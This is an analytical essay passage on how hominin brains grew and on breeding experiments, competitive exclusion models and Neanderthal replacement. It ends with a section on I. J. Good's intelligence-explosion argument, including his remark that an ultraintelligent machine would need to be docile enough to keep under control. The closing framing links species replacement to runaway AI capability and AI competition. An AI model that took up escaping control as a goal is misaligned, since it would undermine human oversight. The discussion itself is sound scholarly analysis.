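Each phase differs statistically from a random walk, in which brain size drifts up or down at random, but this result depends on the width of the intervals. With intervals of 50,000 years, the two growth phases are no longer statistically distinguishable from a random walk, and with intervals of 200,000 years, the two flat phases aren't. Gingerich also found no simple match between the turning points and changes in climate, other animals or hominin behaviour.

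Other papers describe brain size as increasing in steps. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes a gradual trend with jumps about 1.9 million and 100,000 years ago, and links the earlier jump to a period when lakes filled much of the East African Rift. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* objects to social theories of brain growth because competition or cooperation within each species should have produced smooth growth, whereas the skulls show long periods without growth.

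Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite a recent analysis by Du and colleagues in which 64 to 88 per cent of the increase in average brain size arose within lineages, depending on how many species one recognises. This weakens the objection, which would be strongest if, as Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge once proposed, species hardly changed during their existence and the average rose only because larger-brained species outlasted smaller-brained ones.

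Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached a similar conclusion from 285 skulls and 431 estimates of body weight. Because the dates, the family tree and the assignment of fossils to species are uncertain, they repeated every analysis 1,000 times with different plausible versions of each. Within a species, later individuals tended to have larger brains than earlier ones. Differences in brain size between species followed differences in body weight, with no additional trend over time.

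Brain size also increased faster within later species. The increase was slow in *A. africanus*, faster in *H. heidelbergensis* and *H. sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a single weak, constant pressure acted on hominin brains.

Miller and colleagues had already found acceleration with a different method, which used one average per species. They scored four models on how closely they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity, so that lower scores were better. A model of steady growth scored −17.6, and one of accelerating growth scored −23.4. A model in which change accelerated without favouring larger brains scored nearly as well, at −21.9. The scores favour acceleration over steady growth fairly clearly, but they are based on nine species.

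These studies make it likely that brains grew faster relative to body size in the last 700,000 years or so than before. Both teams note that this fits a feedback between brains and culture, language or social rivalry. But a series of unrelated changes in circumstances could also have happened to favour larger brains more strongly later on. A feedback that ran continuously would not easily explain the plateau from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago. The feedback may have stalled until some constraint, such as the supply of energy, was lifted, but nobody has shown that this happened.

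Hominin brains kept growing for a clearly unusual length of time, some two million years with interruptions. Ben‐Dor and Barkai report a survey of 251 fossil series from 53 lineages in which directional change was the best description of only 5 per cent, or 13 per cent with more sensitive methods. When species do change in one direction, they usually seem to do so for less than about 10,000 years, which is too brief for most fossil beds to capture.

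### How little selection the average rate requires

Take a rise from 450 to 1,350 cm³ in two million years. At 25 years a generation that is 80,000 generations, so the average growth per generation is

ln(1,350 / 450) / 80,000 = 1.0986 / 80,000 ≈ 0.000014

or 0.0014 per cent. A population with brains of 1,000 cm³ would have added about 0.014 cm³ in a generation, less than a drop of water.

To compare this rate with those of other traits, biologists divide it by the standard deviation among individuals. Gingerich uses a standard deviation of 10 per cent, based on two large collections of modern brains. The rate is then about 0.00014 standard deviations per generation. His own figure for the whole 3.2 million years is slightly lower, about 0.00011, because it includes the long flat phase at the start. If all the growth took place in his two growth phases, which lasted 1.2 million years in total,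 the rate during those phases was about 0.00023.

The breeder's equation gives the amount of selection this required. If half of the variation in brain size was heritable, the individuals who became parents needed brains averaging only 0.00028 standard deviations larger than the average for everyone born in their generation. If brain size followed a bell curve, that difference would arise if the smallest-brained individual in every 14,000 failed to reproduce and brain size had no effect on how many offspring the others had.

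Selection that weak would be undetectable in any living population. Markov and Markov, by contrast, infer from the brain's expansion and the serious disadvantages of a large brain that selection for larger brains was unusually strong as well as long-lasting. The fossils support only the claim that it was long-lasting, because a trait can triple under very slight selection that keeps the same direction for 80,000 generations.

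However, the calculation gives only the net effect. Intense selection for cleverness may have been almost cancelled out by selection against large-headed babies, who needed more energy and were harder to deliver. Selection may also have reversed often. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, up or down, which is more than a thousand times the long-term rate. The median change per generation in 814 measurements from field studies of living species is almost the same.

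This estimate is uncertain because Gingerich had to extrapolate it from skulls usually thousands of years apart. Errors in dating and differences between individuals can look like rapid evolution. When he grouped the skulls by 100,000-year intervals, the estimate dropped to 0.009, and smoothing the series reduced it to 0.003. The fossils are therefore weak evidence of how strong selection was in any particular generation. They are consistent with both Yudkowsky's view that selection for intelligence became stronger and González-Forero's simulation, in which brains grew without any direct selection on their size.

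### Smaller brains since the last ice age

The growth seems to have stopped before farming began. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 cm³ for *H. sapiens* in the late Palaeolithic, towards the end of the last ice age, and reports shrinkage since then. Gingerich's series also ends with a slight fall.

Researchers still disagree about when human brains shrank and how much of the apparent decline is real. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that brains shrank within the last 3,000 years, perhaps because people in complex societies could rely on what others knew. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data the following year and found no such decline. Bodies also became smaller after the ice age, which would explain part of any decrease in brain size.

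If brains did shrink from 1,499 to 1,350 cm³ over 20,000 years, they changed by about 0.0013 standard deviations per generation, nearly ten times faster than they had grown. But evolutionary rates almost always look higher over short periods, because reversals have less time to cancel earlier changes. A fair comparison would need growth rates over equally short periods, and the fossils are too sparse to measure those.

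### Genetic trends in the last 10,000 years

Researchers can look for recent selection more directly in DNA from ancient skeletons. They first compare the DNA of many living people to find variants that are slightly more common among those with, for example, more years of schooling. They then add up each person's variants, weighted by the strength of these associations, to get a polygenic score. If the average score of ancient people rises over time by more than migration and chance can explain, selection may have favoured something connected with those variants.

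*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. Scores based on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, scores for years of schooling by 0.63, and scores for household income by 1.12. Nearly all of the increase came before about 2,000 years ago. Scores for brain volume showed no detectable trend, so this evidence doesn't suggest that selection changed brain size.

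A change in a score predicts a much smaller change in people's test results. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* reports that the variants researchers have linked to intelligence tests together predict only 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in results. At 4 per cent, a difference of one standard deviation in the score predicts a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in test results (the square root of 0.04). A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in such a score would predict a rise of about 0.15 standard deviations in test results, or roughly two IQ points in 10,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that the variants had the same effects in Bronze Age villages as in modern cities.

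Selection may well not have favoured intelligence itself. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* cautions that studies of intelligence measure performance shaped by Western education. Schooling and household income did not exist in their modern form for most of the period studied, and Akbari and colleagues stress that they can't tell which trait selection favoured. The variants that raise the genetic scores for these traits overlap heavily with variants that reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection on how early farmers' bodies handled food could have raised the schooling score as a side effect.

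Ancestry can also create false signs of selection. Suppose people in the north of a country have more schooling because there are more schools there. Any genetic variant that is more common in the north will then seem to promote schooling, and an ancient migration from the north will look like selection for it. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, guarded against this by taking associations from Europeans and looking for selection only in other parts of the world. Of the 33 traits they tested, only rheumatoid arthritis showed significant evidence of selection in one direction. However, they had far less ancient DNA from outside Europe than from within it, and they did not test any cognitive traits.

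In a similar check, Akbari and colleagues used genetic associations with schooling from East Asian studies, whose patterns of ancestry are unrelated to those of ancient Europe, and the score still rose. The rise also remained, but only weakly, when they used associations from comparisons within families. The trend therefore probably reflects selection on some trait, but the data aren't enough to conclude that the trait is intelligence.

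Selection has reversed direction in modern populations. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) found that, among 409,629 British people, those with higher scores for education and earnings had fewer children. Akbari and colleagues mention the same reversal in Iceland over the past century. The effects are small. Over 30 years of births, several of the British scores moved by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation, and emigration or differences in who volunteered could explain some of that.

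Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui offer an economic explanation for the pattern. Higher earnings make children easier to afford, but they also make time away from work more expensive. The second effect seems to dominate among people with low incomes, where the link between scores and family size is strongest. The link is weak or absent among the better off, and it reverses for some groups of mothers. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports a related pattern, with selection on the timing of births generally strongest among the least educated parents.

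These scores have improved only through the use of very large samples. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* reports that the first large genetic study of schooling, in 2013, examined about 125,000 people and found three variants that explained about 0.02 per cent of the differences in their schooling. Later studies with up to three million people found thousands more variants, each with a very small effect.

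The timing of these trends matters more to the question of self-reinforcing selection than their exact size. Human knowledge and technology grew fastest in the last few centuries, when selection on the genetic variants linked to schooling had faded or reversed, so stronger selection for intelligence did not cause that acceleration.

### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues have bred guppies, small tropical fish, for brain size. Weighing a guppy's brain means killing the guppy, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first. They then weighed the parents' brains, worked out how far each was above or below the size expected for the fish's body length, and bred from the offspring of the most extreme pairs. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that they began with three separate populations of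 75 pairs. They started two lines from each population, one with offspring of the top quarter of pairs and the other with offspring of the bottom quarter. In later generations, they used the offspring of the 30 most extreme pairs in each line.

After two generations, guppies in the large-brained lines had brains 9 per cent larger than those in the small-brained lines. If both sets of lines changed by the same amount in opposite directions, each changed by about 2.2 per cent a generation. The hominin average was 0.0014 per cent a generation, so the guppies changed roughly 1,600 times faster. Using the full difference between the lines would double the ratio, while using only the periods when hominin brains were growing would reduce it to about 900.

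The ratio overstates how exceptional the guppies were. If the standard deviation of their brain size is about 10 per cent of the mean, as it is in humans, a change of 2.2 per cent is 0.22 standard deviations, not far above the median change in those field studies of wild species. Many populations can change this fast for a generation or two. At that pace a brain would triple in size in about 51 generations, but no vertebrate is known to have sustained such growth for that long.

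The guppies' response to selection seems to have already begun to slow, though the figures are too uncertain to establish this firmly. The gap in brain size between the lines grew by about 4.5 percentage points a generation over the first two generations, but by only 2.3 points a generation over the next two, reaching 13.6 per cent according to *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*. For the fifth generation, that paper gives a gap of about 12.5 per cent, while *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* gives 15.4 per cent, with 11.9 per cent more neurons in the larger-brained line.

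The large-brained guppies had smaller guts, by 8 per cent in females and 20 per cent in males, and produced fewer offspring. This fits the idea that an animal with a fixed supply of energy must use less elsewhere to support a larger brain. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop that idea, warned in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* against extending the result beyond guppies, since the trade-offs may differ in other species.

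It is less certain whether the fish became cleverer. The researchers trained females to expect food beside a card with either two or four symbols. When tested without food, the large-brained females swam to the correct card more often. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that these fish might simply have been hungrier or have seen the cards better. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that all the fish had eaten during training and that untrained fish showed no preference linked to brain size. They also found no difference in willingness to eat, but that test used only 24 fish, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

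Later experiments gave mixed results. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But when Kotrschal and other researchers repeatedly switched which choice brought a reward, brain size did not predict the fish's learning strategies. The lines also differed in temperament, and a bolder fish can do better in a test without being better at learning. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014) reports that large-brained guppies explored more, released less of the stress hormone cortisol and were slower to try an unfamiliar food.

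### A century of maize and sixty years of foxes

Breeding can sustain rapid change for much longer than the guppy experiment lasted. The longest experiment of this kind began in 1896, when the chemist Cyril Hopkins analysed 163 ears of maize at the University of Illinois and started breeding lines from those highest and lowest in oil and protein. Over 100 generations, the high-oil line went from about 5 per cent oil to about 20 per cent. That is an average compound increase of around 1.4 per cent a generation for a century, a thousand times the average rate for hominin brains.

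At the start, no ear contained close to 20 per cent oil. Selection brought together variants that had been scattered among many plants, and new mutations probably added to them. When breeders reversed the direction of selection in some lines after 48 generations, those lines changed direction too, so they must still have had plenty of heritable variation. The low-oil line was limited instead by its oil content, which fell so close to zero that there was almost none left to remove.

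Dmitri Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, selected for behaviour instead. In 1959 he began breeding farmed foxes for tameness, usually allowing only about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females to reproduce. Lyudmila Trut, who continued the work, reported in 1999 that 18 per cent of the tenth generation belonged to the tamest class, which sought out people and licked them as dogs do. The share rose to 35 per cent by the twentieth generation and 70 to 80 per cent by the time of her report.

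Some of the tame foxes had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches. Nobody had selected for these traits, and they became famous as by-products of tameness. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the founding animals came from farms that had bred foxes for decades, and that some of the traits were older than the experiment, though the rise in tameness is not in doubt.

In 2021, Erin Hecht and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 foxes and found that both those bred for tameness and those from a separate line bred for aggression had more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes. Selecting for opposite kinds of behaviour had enlarged parts of the brain in both lines, even though the breeders did not choose parents for brain size.

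### Why breeding is fast, and what stops it

Breeders usually select far more strongly on any one trait than nature does. If a trait has a bell-shaped distribution and a breeder keeps the top quarter of the population, the chosen parents are on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. To produce the hominin trend, parents had to average only 0.00028 standard deviations above the mean, less than 1/4,000 as much. Breeders also keep the same goal every year, whereas in the wild a drought or a new predator can reverse the direction of selection within a generation.

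The third reason is that the drawbacks of a larger brain matter less under breeding. In a stream, a guppy with a small gut and lower fertility leaves fewer descendants, which counts against any advantage its brain gives it. Breeders give guppies regular meals and keep them away from predators, and they can ignore the lower fertility as long as each chosen pair has enough young to supply the next generation.

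This arrangement works only while the breeder maintains it. The high-oil and high-protein maize lines yield much less grain than ordinary varieties and would compete poorly with them. When breeders stop selecting for a trait, natural selection for survival and fertility tends to reverse the change. Human brains evolved without a breeder's support, so in every generation the benefits of their size had to outweigh the burdens.

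Breeding also uses up the heritable variation it depends on, within tens of generations in a small population. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* attributes the guppies' quick response to variation already present in the population. Hominins had 80,000 generations in which new mutations could replace lost variation, so the disadvantages of a larger brain are more likely to have limited them than a lack of variation.

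Side effects also limit selection for larger brains. A gene that enlarges the brain may also shrink the gut or make the animal bolder, and stronger selection on the brain changes these traits faster too. Eventually, the animals may become too infertile or unhealthy for the breeder to continue.

None of these experiments involves selection that reinforces itself. The guppies' brains changed quickly because people kept choosing the extreme pairs, and a larger brain in one generation did not make the next round of selection stronger.

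Richard Lenski's twelve cultures of bacteria have evolved since 1988 in an unchanging environment, with no breeder selecting for particular traits. Every day his laboratory moves one per cent of each culture into fresh sugar solution, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Any harmful side effect of a mutation immediately makes that mutation less likely to spread.

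The curve fitted to their fitness gives the proportional gain per generation as

0.095 × 0.00515 / (1 + 0.00515t)

where t is the number of generations since the start. At first, this is 0.049 per cent. After 50,000 generations it is 0.00019 per cent, about 260 times less.

One of the twelve populations did make a sudden leap. After about 31,000 generations, it evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the solution from the beginning, and its numbers rose severalfold. The other eleven had not evolved this ability after twice as many generations.

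## When a growing lineage replaces its competitors

When one of the twelve populations in Lenski's experiment began to feed on citrate, the other eleven were unaffected because each population lives in its own flask. Even inside that one flask, bacteria that could not use citrate survived beside those that could for more than 10,000 generations before dying out. A lineage that gains a large advantage therefore displaces its rivals only if it also takes something they need.

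### Two species on one food

In the early 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in tubes with a fixed ration of food. *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* each thrived alone, but when they shared a tube, *P. caudatum* died out within weeks. Gause then paired *P. caudatum* with *P. bursaria*, and both survived, with one feeding mostly on bacteria floating in the upper part of the tube and the other on yeast at the bottom.

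Ecologists call the first outcome competitive exclusion: one population disappears because another makes more effective use of the same limiting resource, the one whose supply determines how many individuals can live. If that resource is food, the species that can maintain its numbers on the least food wins, because it multiplies until there is so little food that its rival starves.

A standard model, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, shows how much overlap exclusion requires:

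dN₁/dt = r₁ × N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + b × N₂) / M₁)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of the two species, r₁ is the growth rate of species 1 when uncrowded, and M₁ is its carrying capacity, the number the habitat could support if species 1 had it to itself. The overlap b is 1 if a member of species 2 takes as much from species 1 as another member of species 1 would, and 0 if the two don't compete at all. A matching equation describes species 2. Once species 2 has filled the habitat, N₂ equals M₂, and species 1 dies out if

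b > M₁ / M₂

If the habitat can support 20 of species 1 or 50 of species 2, any overlap above 0.4 is enough for species 2 to eliminate species 1. The growth rates don't appear in this condition, so breeding faster does not by itself remove a rival. The model assumes the species meet everywhere. If species 1 has a refuge that species 2 can't enter, it survives there however strong the competition is elsewhere.

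### When being larger is itself an advantage

In the 1970s the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster, who were studying the origin of life, asked what happens when a population's growth depends on its size in other ways. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry later extended their analysis. They used this growth law:

dx/dt = k × x^p

Here x is the size of the population and k measures how efficiently it reproduces. Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, k × x^(p−1). When p is 1, this rate is the same at every size, and growth is exponential. When p is below 1, the rate falls as the population grows. Some short strands of genetic material behave like this because they stick to their own copies and can't be copied while paired. When p is above 1, the rate rises with size. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it occurs when two molecules have to meet to make a third, for example.

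Take two populations with k = 1 that start at 1.1 and 1.0. By time 0.9 they have reached these sizes:

| p | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2.25 | 2.10 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

At p = ½ the leader's relative advantage shrinks, and at p = 1 the leader stays 1.1 times as large as the rival. At p = 2 the solution is x₀ / (1 − x₀kt), where x₀ is the starting size, and it reaches infinity at time 1 / (x₀k). The leader gets there at 1/1.1, or about 0.91, when the rival has reached only 11.

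Under these laws, whether a more efficient newcomer overtakes an established population can depend on p. Suppose the newcomer has k = 2 and starts at 0.1, while the established population has k = 1 and starts at 1. At p = 1, the newcomer catches up at time 2.3 and then pulls ahead. At p = 2, the established population reaches infinity at time 1, when the newcomer has grown only from 0.1 to 0.125.

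Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, apply the same laws to a vessel of fixed capacity, where an outflow removes both populations in proportion to their numbers. In their equations, the newcomer, which is twice as efficient, increases its share at p = 2 only if it already makes up more than a third of the total. At p = 1 it replaces the other population from any starting size. At p = ½ both survive, and the less efficient population makes up a fifth of the total. Szathmáry calls these outcomes "survival of the common", "survival of the fittest" and "survival of everybody", respectively.

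No real population becomes infinite, and limits on room matter as much as the growth exponent. If room were unlimited, the trailing population in the first example with p = 2 would also reach infinity, at time 1, only 0.09 later than the leader. A small lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses up something the rival needs before the rival catches up.

Once a lineage has replaced its competitors, it can be very hard to displace. *Hypercycle* describes rings of molecules in which each molecule helps copy the next. After one ring has taken over, even a more efficient ring is very unlikely to replace it, which may be why all life uses nearly the same genetic code.

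The exponent also depends on the conditions for growth, not only on what is reproducing. Kamimura and Kaneko simulated two kinds of molecule that help to copy each other, for which the simple equations predict p = 2. The molecules grew hyperbolically when copying was slow. But when copying was fast, they formed a crowded clump in which only those at the edge had room for new copies, so growth became slower than exponential.

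The survival of everybody also has limits. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (2023) finds that an established population with p = 1 can never keep out a newcomer with p below 1. This is because, when p is below 1, the formula makes a population's percentage growth rate rise without limit as the population becomes rarer. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, including Szathmáry, regard this as an artefact in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (2026). They model the pairing of strands explicitly, so a rare type grows at a finite rate and disappears if that rate is too low. In their model, an exponential type can also come to dominate in concentrated conditions even if it copies itself more slowly than its competitors.

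### A small, skilled population against a larger one

People have children more or less independently of one another, which suggests p = 1. But if a larger population preserves more skills, and those skills support a larger population, growth can reinforce itself as it does when p is above 1. In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki added this feedback to the Lotka–Volterra model to explain the disappearance of the Neanderthals. Modern humans settled in Europe about 45,000 years ago, and within roughly 5,000 years the Neanderthals had disappeared from most or all of it.

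In a model of competition between modern humans and Neanderthals, larger populations are more likely to innovate, and a higher level of culture raises the carrying capacity. A small group of modern humans could displace a larger Neanderthal population if its cultural advantage was large enough and its numbers exceeded a threshold. Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction* reports that this threshold falls as the cultural advantage grows, and as culture changes more slowly relative to population size. The second effect makes sense because slower cultural change gives a small group more time to multiply before it loses skills that only a large group can maintain. The threshold is lower still if a cultural lead also makes the group a stronger competitor.

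In a later version, the same team and two colleagues gave both species identical abilities (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018, *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*). In one simulation, half of any settled population is skilled, and a region supports 50 people if at least 11 of them are skilled but only 20 otherwise. A population of 20 stays at 20 because it has only 10 skilled members, while a population of 50 has 25 and stays at 50. Neanderthals start at 20 per region and modern humans at 50.

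With an overlap of 0.5, modern humans advance in two waves. In the sparse first wave, about 13 of each species live side by side. Then migrants from the crowded regions behind raise the number of skilled people above the threshold, the modern population grows to 50, and the Neanderthals disappear. With an overlap of 0.1, which is below the ratio of 20 to 50, about 15 Neanderthals survive alongside 48 modern humans.

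The model therefore produces displacement without any difference in intelligence. Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) emphasised this point, noting that the two species had brains of essentially the same size. But the model does not explain the head start. Wakano and colleagues attribute it to historical accident and concede that this may look like special pleading, although replacement still occurs in their simulations when only some modern human regions start in the larger state.

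The link between population and culture is also disputed. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects it, and surveys of recent hunter-gatherers find no correlation between population size and the number of tool types. Aoki has replied that the surveyed groups may all be in just one of the two states, in which case no correlation would be expected. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

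Yirka (2016), in *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority*, raises a simpler difficulty by asking why the Neanderthals did not copy the newcomers. Wakano and colleagues leave copying between species out of their equations. The team suggests that the decisive skill was making small stone blades called bladelets, but Neanderthals in France made them too, though less often than modern humans did. The economist Robin Hanson's observation that species cannot copy each other's innovations holds for genes, but it is less certain for two kinds of human living in neighbouring valleys.

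### Chance, climate and interbreeding

The Neanderthal population was small. Genetic estimates put its effective size, the number of breeding individuals that would account for its low diversity, at around 3,000 to 4,000 for most of Neanderthal history. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, argue that such small numbers might have led to extinction even without competition. Close relatives have less healthy children, a run of bad luck can wipe out a small group, and mates become hard to find, which is an example of an Allee effect, a fall in the growth rate when numbers are low. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* finds signs of inbreeding in bones from one cave.

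This explanation doesn't account well for the timing. Neanderthals had survived at similarly low numbers for more than 300,000 years, then disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival. Small numbers made them vulnerable, but something probably changed before they died out.

Climate as an explanation has a similar problem, since Neanderthals had recovered from many earlier cold periods. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* finds that their numbers fell even though the area of suitable territory did not. It suggests that they became confined to separate pockets, some of which deteriorated, and could no longer exchange mates. Competition also depended on local conditions, and *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* links how long the two groups overlapped to the supply of grazing animals. According to *Regional impacts of climate change and its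 relevance to human evolution*, Neanderthals lasted until about 36,000 years ago in southern Iberia, where modern humans had not yet settled. That would make the region a clear refuge, but other researchers think contamination made the Iberian remains look several thousand years too young.

Replacement might also have happened by chance. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017), Neanderthals and modern humans are equally fit, and each territory passes to one or the other at random. Modern humans keep arriving from Africa, but no new Neanderthals arrive from elsewhere, so eventually only modern humans remain.

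Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, tested chance against a real advantage. They simulated a line of 100 bands, half of them Neanderthal. Bands die at random, and a copy of a neighbouring band fills each gap. When a gap opens at the border, modern humans take it with probability f, and their chance of eventually holding the whole line is

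1 / (1 + ((1 − f) / f)^50)

This gives 50 per cent at f = 0.5, 88 per cent at 0.51 and 98 per cent at 0.52. An advantage too small to leave a trace in the archaeological record could have been almost decisive. Replacement by chance also took about five times as long as replacement with an advantage of f = 0.55. To complete a replacement by chance in the 10,000 years that Shultz and colleagues allow, bands would have had to last only four years on average, which is too short to raise children.

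This second result depends heavily on the number of bands, because the time needed for replacement by chance grows with the square of that number. With 45 bands instead of 100, their own formula gives bands a plausible lifespan of about 20 years. Their better objection to Kolodny and Feldman is that one-way migration may itself amount to an advantage. That advantage need not be intelligence, since Africa may simply have supported more people. In Stanford University's *How migrations and other population dynamics could have shaped early human culture*, Kolodny puts the Neanderthal population at roughly a third of the modern human one and considers it unclear in what way modern humans were "better".

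The first Neanderthal genome, published in 2010, settled an old argument by showing that modern humans and Neanderthals had interbred. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* (Currat and Excoffier, 2004) had concluded from a simulation that they interbred little or not at all. People outside Africa typically carry about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. In 2020 researchers reported around 0.3 per cent in Africans, much of it probably brought back by migrants from Eurasia.

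Some researchers have therefore proposed that the Neanderthals were absorbed. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) models small groups of modern humans repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities. If newcomers make up 5 per cent of a community each time, the Neanderthal share after n rounds is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to 2 per cent after 76 rounds. If the populations had instead merged once, at Kolodny's ratio of one to three, their descendants would have started with 25 per cent Neanderthal ancestry, and natural selection would have had to remove most of it.

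If Neanderthals disappeared through dilution, the last of them should also have had modern human ancestors. In 2018, Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues found no sign of recent modern human ancestry in the genomes of five late Neanderthals. Five individuals can't rule out dilution elsewhere, but most Neanderthals probably left no living descendants. Competition with modern humans is the most likely main cause of their disappearance, given the timing and the finding in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) that the two species used similar habitats. The evidence does not show that modern humans were more intelligent.

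### Mammoths, moa and other large animals

Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, most of the world's largest land animals died out, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and rhinoceros-sized marsupials. Australia lost nearly 90 per cent of its genera of large mammals and the Americas lost more than 70 per cent, compared with about a third in northern Eurasia and a fifth in Africa. The losses were worst where people arrived last, among animals that had never encountered hominins.

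People ate most of these animals rather than competing with them, so this was not competitive exclusion. Large animals breed slowly, so hunters can eliminate them by killing a small share each year. If a herd can grow by at most 3 per cent a year and hunters take 4 per cent, a population of 100,000 is gone in about 1,150 years. A specialised predator would starve as its prey became rare, and the prey could recover, but people ate many other foods and could go on killing the occasional mammoth until none were left. Large carnivores that depended on the same prey also died out, and humans did compete with them.

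Researchers still argue over how much climate contributed to these extinctions, especially in the Americas, where people spread as the last ice age was ending. *A "Quasi-Rapid" Extinction Population Dynamics and Mammoths Overkill* shows that a simple model of growing human numbers and defenceless prey can match the archaeological dates, but this match can't rule out climate as a cause. Islands provide better evidence. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after they vanished from the mainland. New Zealand's giant flightless birds, the moa, disappeared within about two centuries of the first human settlement, without any comparable change in climate.

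### Why chimpanzees are still here

The chimpanzee and human lineages split at least six million years ago. For almost all the time since, the widening difference in intelligence did chimpanzees no obvious harm. Chimpanzees ate mainly fruit and lived largely in forests, while hominins came to depend on meat, roots and more open country, so the overlap b was close to zero and the forest gave chimpanzees a refuge. Most other species were safer still, because people used little of what those species lived on, and small animals breed fast enough to withstand hunting.

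Under the condition for exclusion, b > M₁ / M₂, a very small overlap protects the weaker competitor only until the stronger one becomes very numerous. There were perhaps a million chimpanzees around 1900, and there are now over eight billion people. At that ratio, an overlap of little more than 0.0001 would be enough for exclusion. Chimpanzees eat much the same food as before, but the overlap has grown because farmers and loggers clear the forest. Between 170,000 and 300,000 chimpanzees remain, and hunting and disease have contributed to the decline. By one estimate from 2018, wild mammals make up 4 per cent of the total weight of the world's mammals, and people and livestock make up the rest.

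Human brains did not grow during this expansion. Intelligence helped make the expansion possible, but it threatened chimpanzees only after farming and industry had multiplied human numbers and given people a use for the forest. An equally intelligent species that stayed rare, or had no use for the land, might have left chimpanzees alone indefinitely.

The spread of farming into Europe, which began more than 8,000 years ago, separates the effect of numbers from that of intelligence even more clearly, because farmers and hunter-gatherers belonged to the same species. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* estimates from ancient DNA that the two groups shared about a fifth of their resources and that farmers were about five times as numerous. If those population sizes reflect carrying capacities, M₁ / M₂ is also about a fifth, which puts hunter-gatherers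 at the threshold of exclusion. This fits with the two groups living near each other for a long time in central Europe.

Unlike a separate species, hunter-gatherers could also take up farming or marry into farming communities, and their share of the farmers' ancestry rose in some areas after the first expansion. Their way of life largely disappeared from Europe, but many of them have living descendants. A leader's advantage lasts only while others can't adopt it, and this matters equally for competition among AI developers.

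## From human origins to self-improving machines, 1965 to 2013

The prediction that machine intelligence will take off began as an argument about design. Its proponents later added the comparison with the evolution of human ancestors as supporting evidence.

### Good's explosion and organisms that redesign themselves

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it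 was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

An explosion requires more than the ability of each machine to design a better one. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as capable as the original. But if the first improvement is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, every machine still designs a better one, yet none is ever 22 per cent better than the first. Good's conclusion therefore needs a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers later called the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

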